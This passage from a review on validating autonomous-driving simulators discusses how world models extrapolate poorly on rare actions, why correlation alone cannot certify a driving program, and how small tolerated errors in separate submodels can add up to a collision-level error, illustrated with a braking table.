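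They argue that a world model is most likely to be wrong about actions that are rare in its recordings. A program under test may brake or swerve where human drivers almost never did, so the world model has to extrapolate. It can also be wrong about common actions. If it were trained on the brake-pad fleet's records, it would overrate hard braking, just as Sim-90 did. Only comparing its predictions with what happens when the program controls real cars would reveal that error, so the evidence at level 4 matters most.

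Oefinger and colleagues also argue that engineers can measure the gap between a conventional simulator and reality, but that a world model's gap is immeasurable because the model generates futures that nobody has recorded. The second claim seems too strong, because an assessor can replay a world model's test cases on a track in the same way that Fremont and colleagues replayed theirs. Level 4 requires a measurement of this kind, and the indoor experiments show that conventional simulators need it too.

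The correlation that level 4 requires may not be enough either. Suppose three driving programs complete 90, 80 and 70 per cent of their runs in simulation but only 50, 40 and 30 per cent in reality. The correlation is perfect, so a developer could use the simulator to pick the best program. But if a program must complete 60 per cent of its runs to pass, all three would pass in simulation but fail in reality. To certify a program, the assessor also needs to know how much the simulated and real completion rates differ.

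### When the parts are credible and the whole is not

Engineers often build a simulator from submodels made by different teams or suppliers. Each supplier may have good evidence for its own submodel. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026), in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, point out that the assembled simulator can still be unacceptable, because errors that are tolerable in each submodel can add up.

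For example, suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, and the carmaker lets each of three submodels be wrong by up to 2 metres:

| | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the sensor detects the obstacle | 62 m | 60 m |
| Distance travelled before the brakes act | 10 m | 12 m |
| Distance travelled while braking | 50 m | 52 m |
| Space left when the car stops | 2 m | −4 m (a collision) |

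All three submodels are within their limits, but the assembly is wrong by 6 metres, so the simulated car stops in time and the real one does not. If one of the errors had gone the other way, it would have cancelled one of the others, and the assembly would have been wrong by only 2 metres. The carmaker can't tell from the limits on the individual parts whether the errors will add up or partly cancel.

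Connecting submodels can also cause errors that none of them has alone. A connected submodel gets inputs from other submodels, and those inputs may fall outside the range in which its supplier tested it. For example, a brake model that is accurate for cold brakes may be wrong when another submodel gives it a higher brake temperature.

However, one inaccurate component doesn't always make the whole simulation inaccurate. In the indoor experiments of Lambertenghi and colleagues, the radius of the simulated car's left turning circle was wrong by 45 per cent. Yet when the planner received the true positions of the obstacles, the simulated and real paths differed by only 0.25 metres, presumably because the controller kept correcting the steering.

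The whole assembly can be compared with real data, as in Pronskikh's method of building a simulator in levels, but Barbedienne and colleagues observe that such data are often missing because the product is still at an early stage of design or the companies can't share their tests. They review seven families of methods, including standards for documenting each model and statistical measures of how much each input affects the result, and find that none solves the problem. They suggest replacing one submodel at a time with a deliberately worse version and seeing how much the final result changes, though they have not tried this in an experiment. It could show which parts most need checking, but it would not reveal a mistake shared by two submodels.
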